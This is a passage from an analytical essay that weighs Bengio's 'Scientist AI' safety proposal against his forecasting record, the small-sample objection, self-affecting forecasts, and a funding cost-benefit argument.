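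Others may prefer to judge Bengio by his own record. In the 2015 review *Deep learning*, he, LeCun and Hinton were right about most of the goals they named, but their predictions about methods had mixed results. That is a better record than Ghahramani's, but it supports the same distinction between goals and methods, and the guarantee concerns a method. Bengio also says he misjudged the dangers of AI. He had known the arguments for more than a decade, but until ChatGPT appeared he believed the danger was too far off to matter. He now thinks he believed this because he wanted to feel good about his work. His willingness to change his mind is a reason to trust him more, but given his explanation for the mistake, there is also reason to check his current optimism against results.

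The small sample is a more serious objection. A record of perhaps four or five independent opinions, partly selected with hindsight, can't support a precise discount. It can still be a corrective for someone who had no particular expectation and was inclined to take an elegant theory as a sign of practical success, but it should change very little for anyone who was already sceptical.

Forecasts can also affect their own outcomes. If governments believed that Scientist AI had a 3% chance of success, they might withhold funding and make the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues deal with the same problem in their predictor by having it estimate what would happen if it released a particular answer. A funder can similarly ask for two probabilities, one with the grant and one without. If the chance of success is 5% without the grant and 15% with it, the grant adds ten percentage points, and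 the funder's decision doesn't invalidate either forecast.

Bengio answers such doubts by arguing that even a 1% risk of human extinction is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try a promising method, whatever its chances. Wiblin presents the opposing argument of many safety researchers. If improving current systems could cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 10%, a method like Scientist AI would add only a quarter as much benefit, even if it removed all the remaining risk. Bengio replies that the world should pay for both approaches.

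The discount helps to decide how much to spend on Scientist AI. On Wiblin's figures, a 4% chance of removing the last ten percentage points of risk would reduce the risk by 0.4 points on average. C$300 million would be a cheap price for that reduction in a danger to everyone alive. But a government that relaxed its other precautions because it expected Scientist AI to arrive in time would, on the same figures, have a 96% chance of being wrong.
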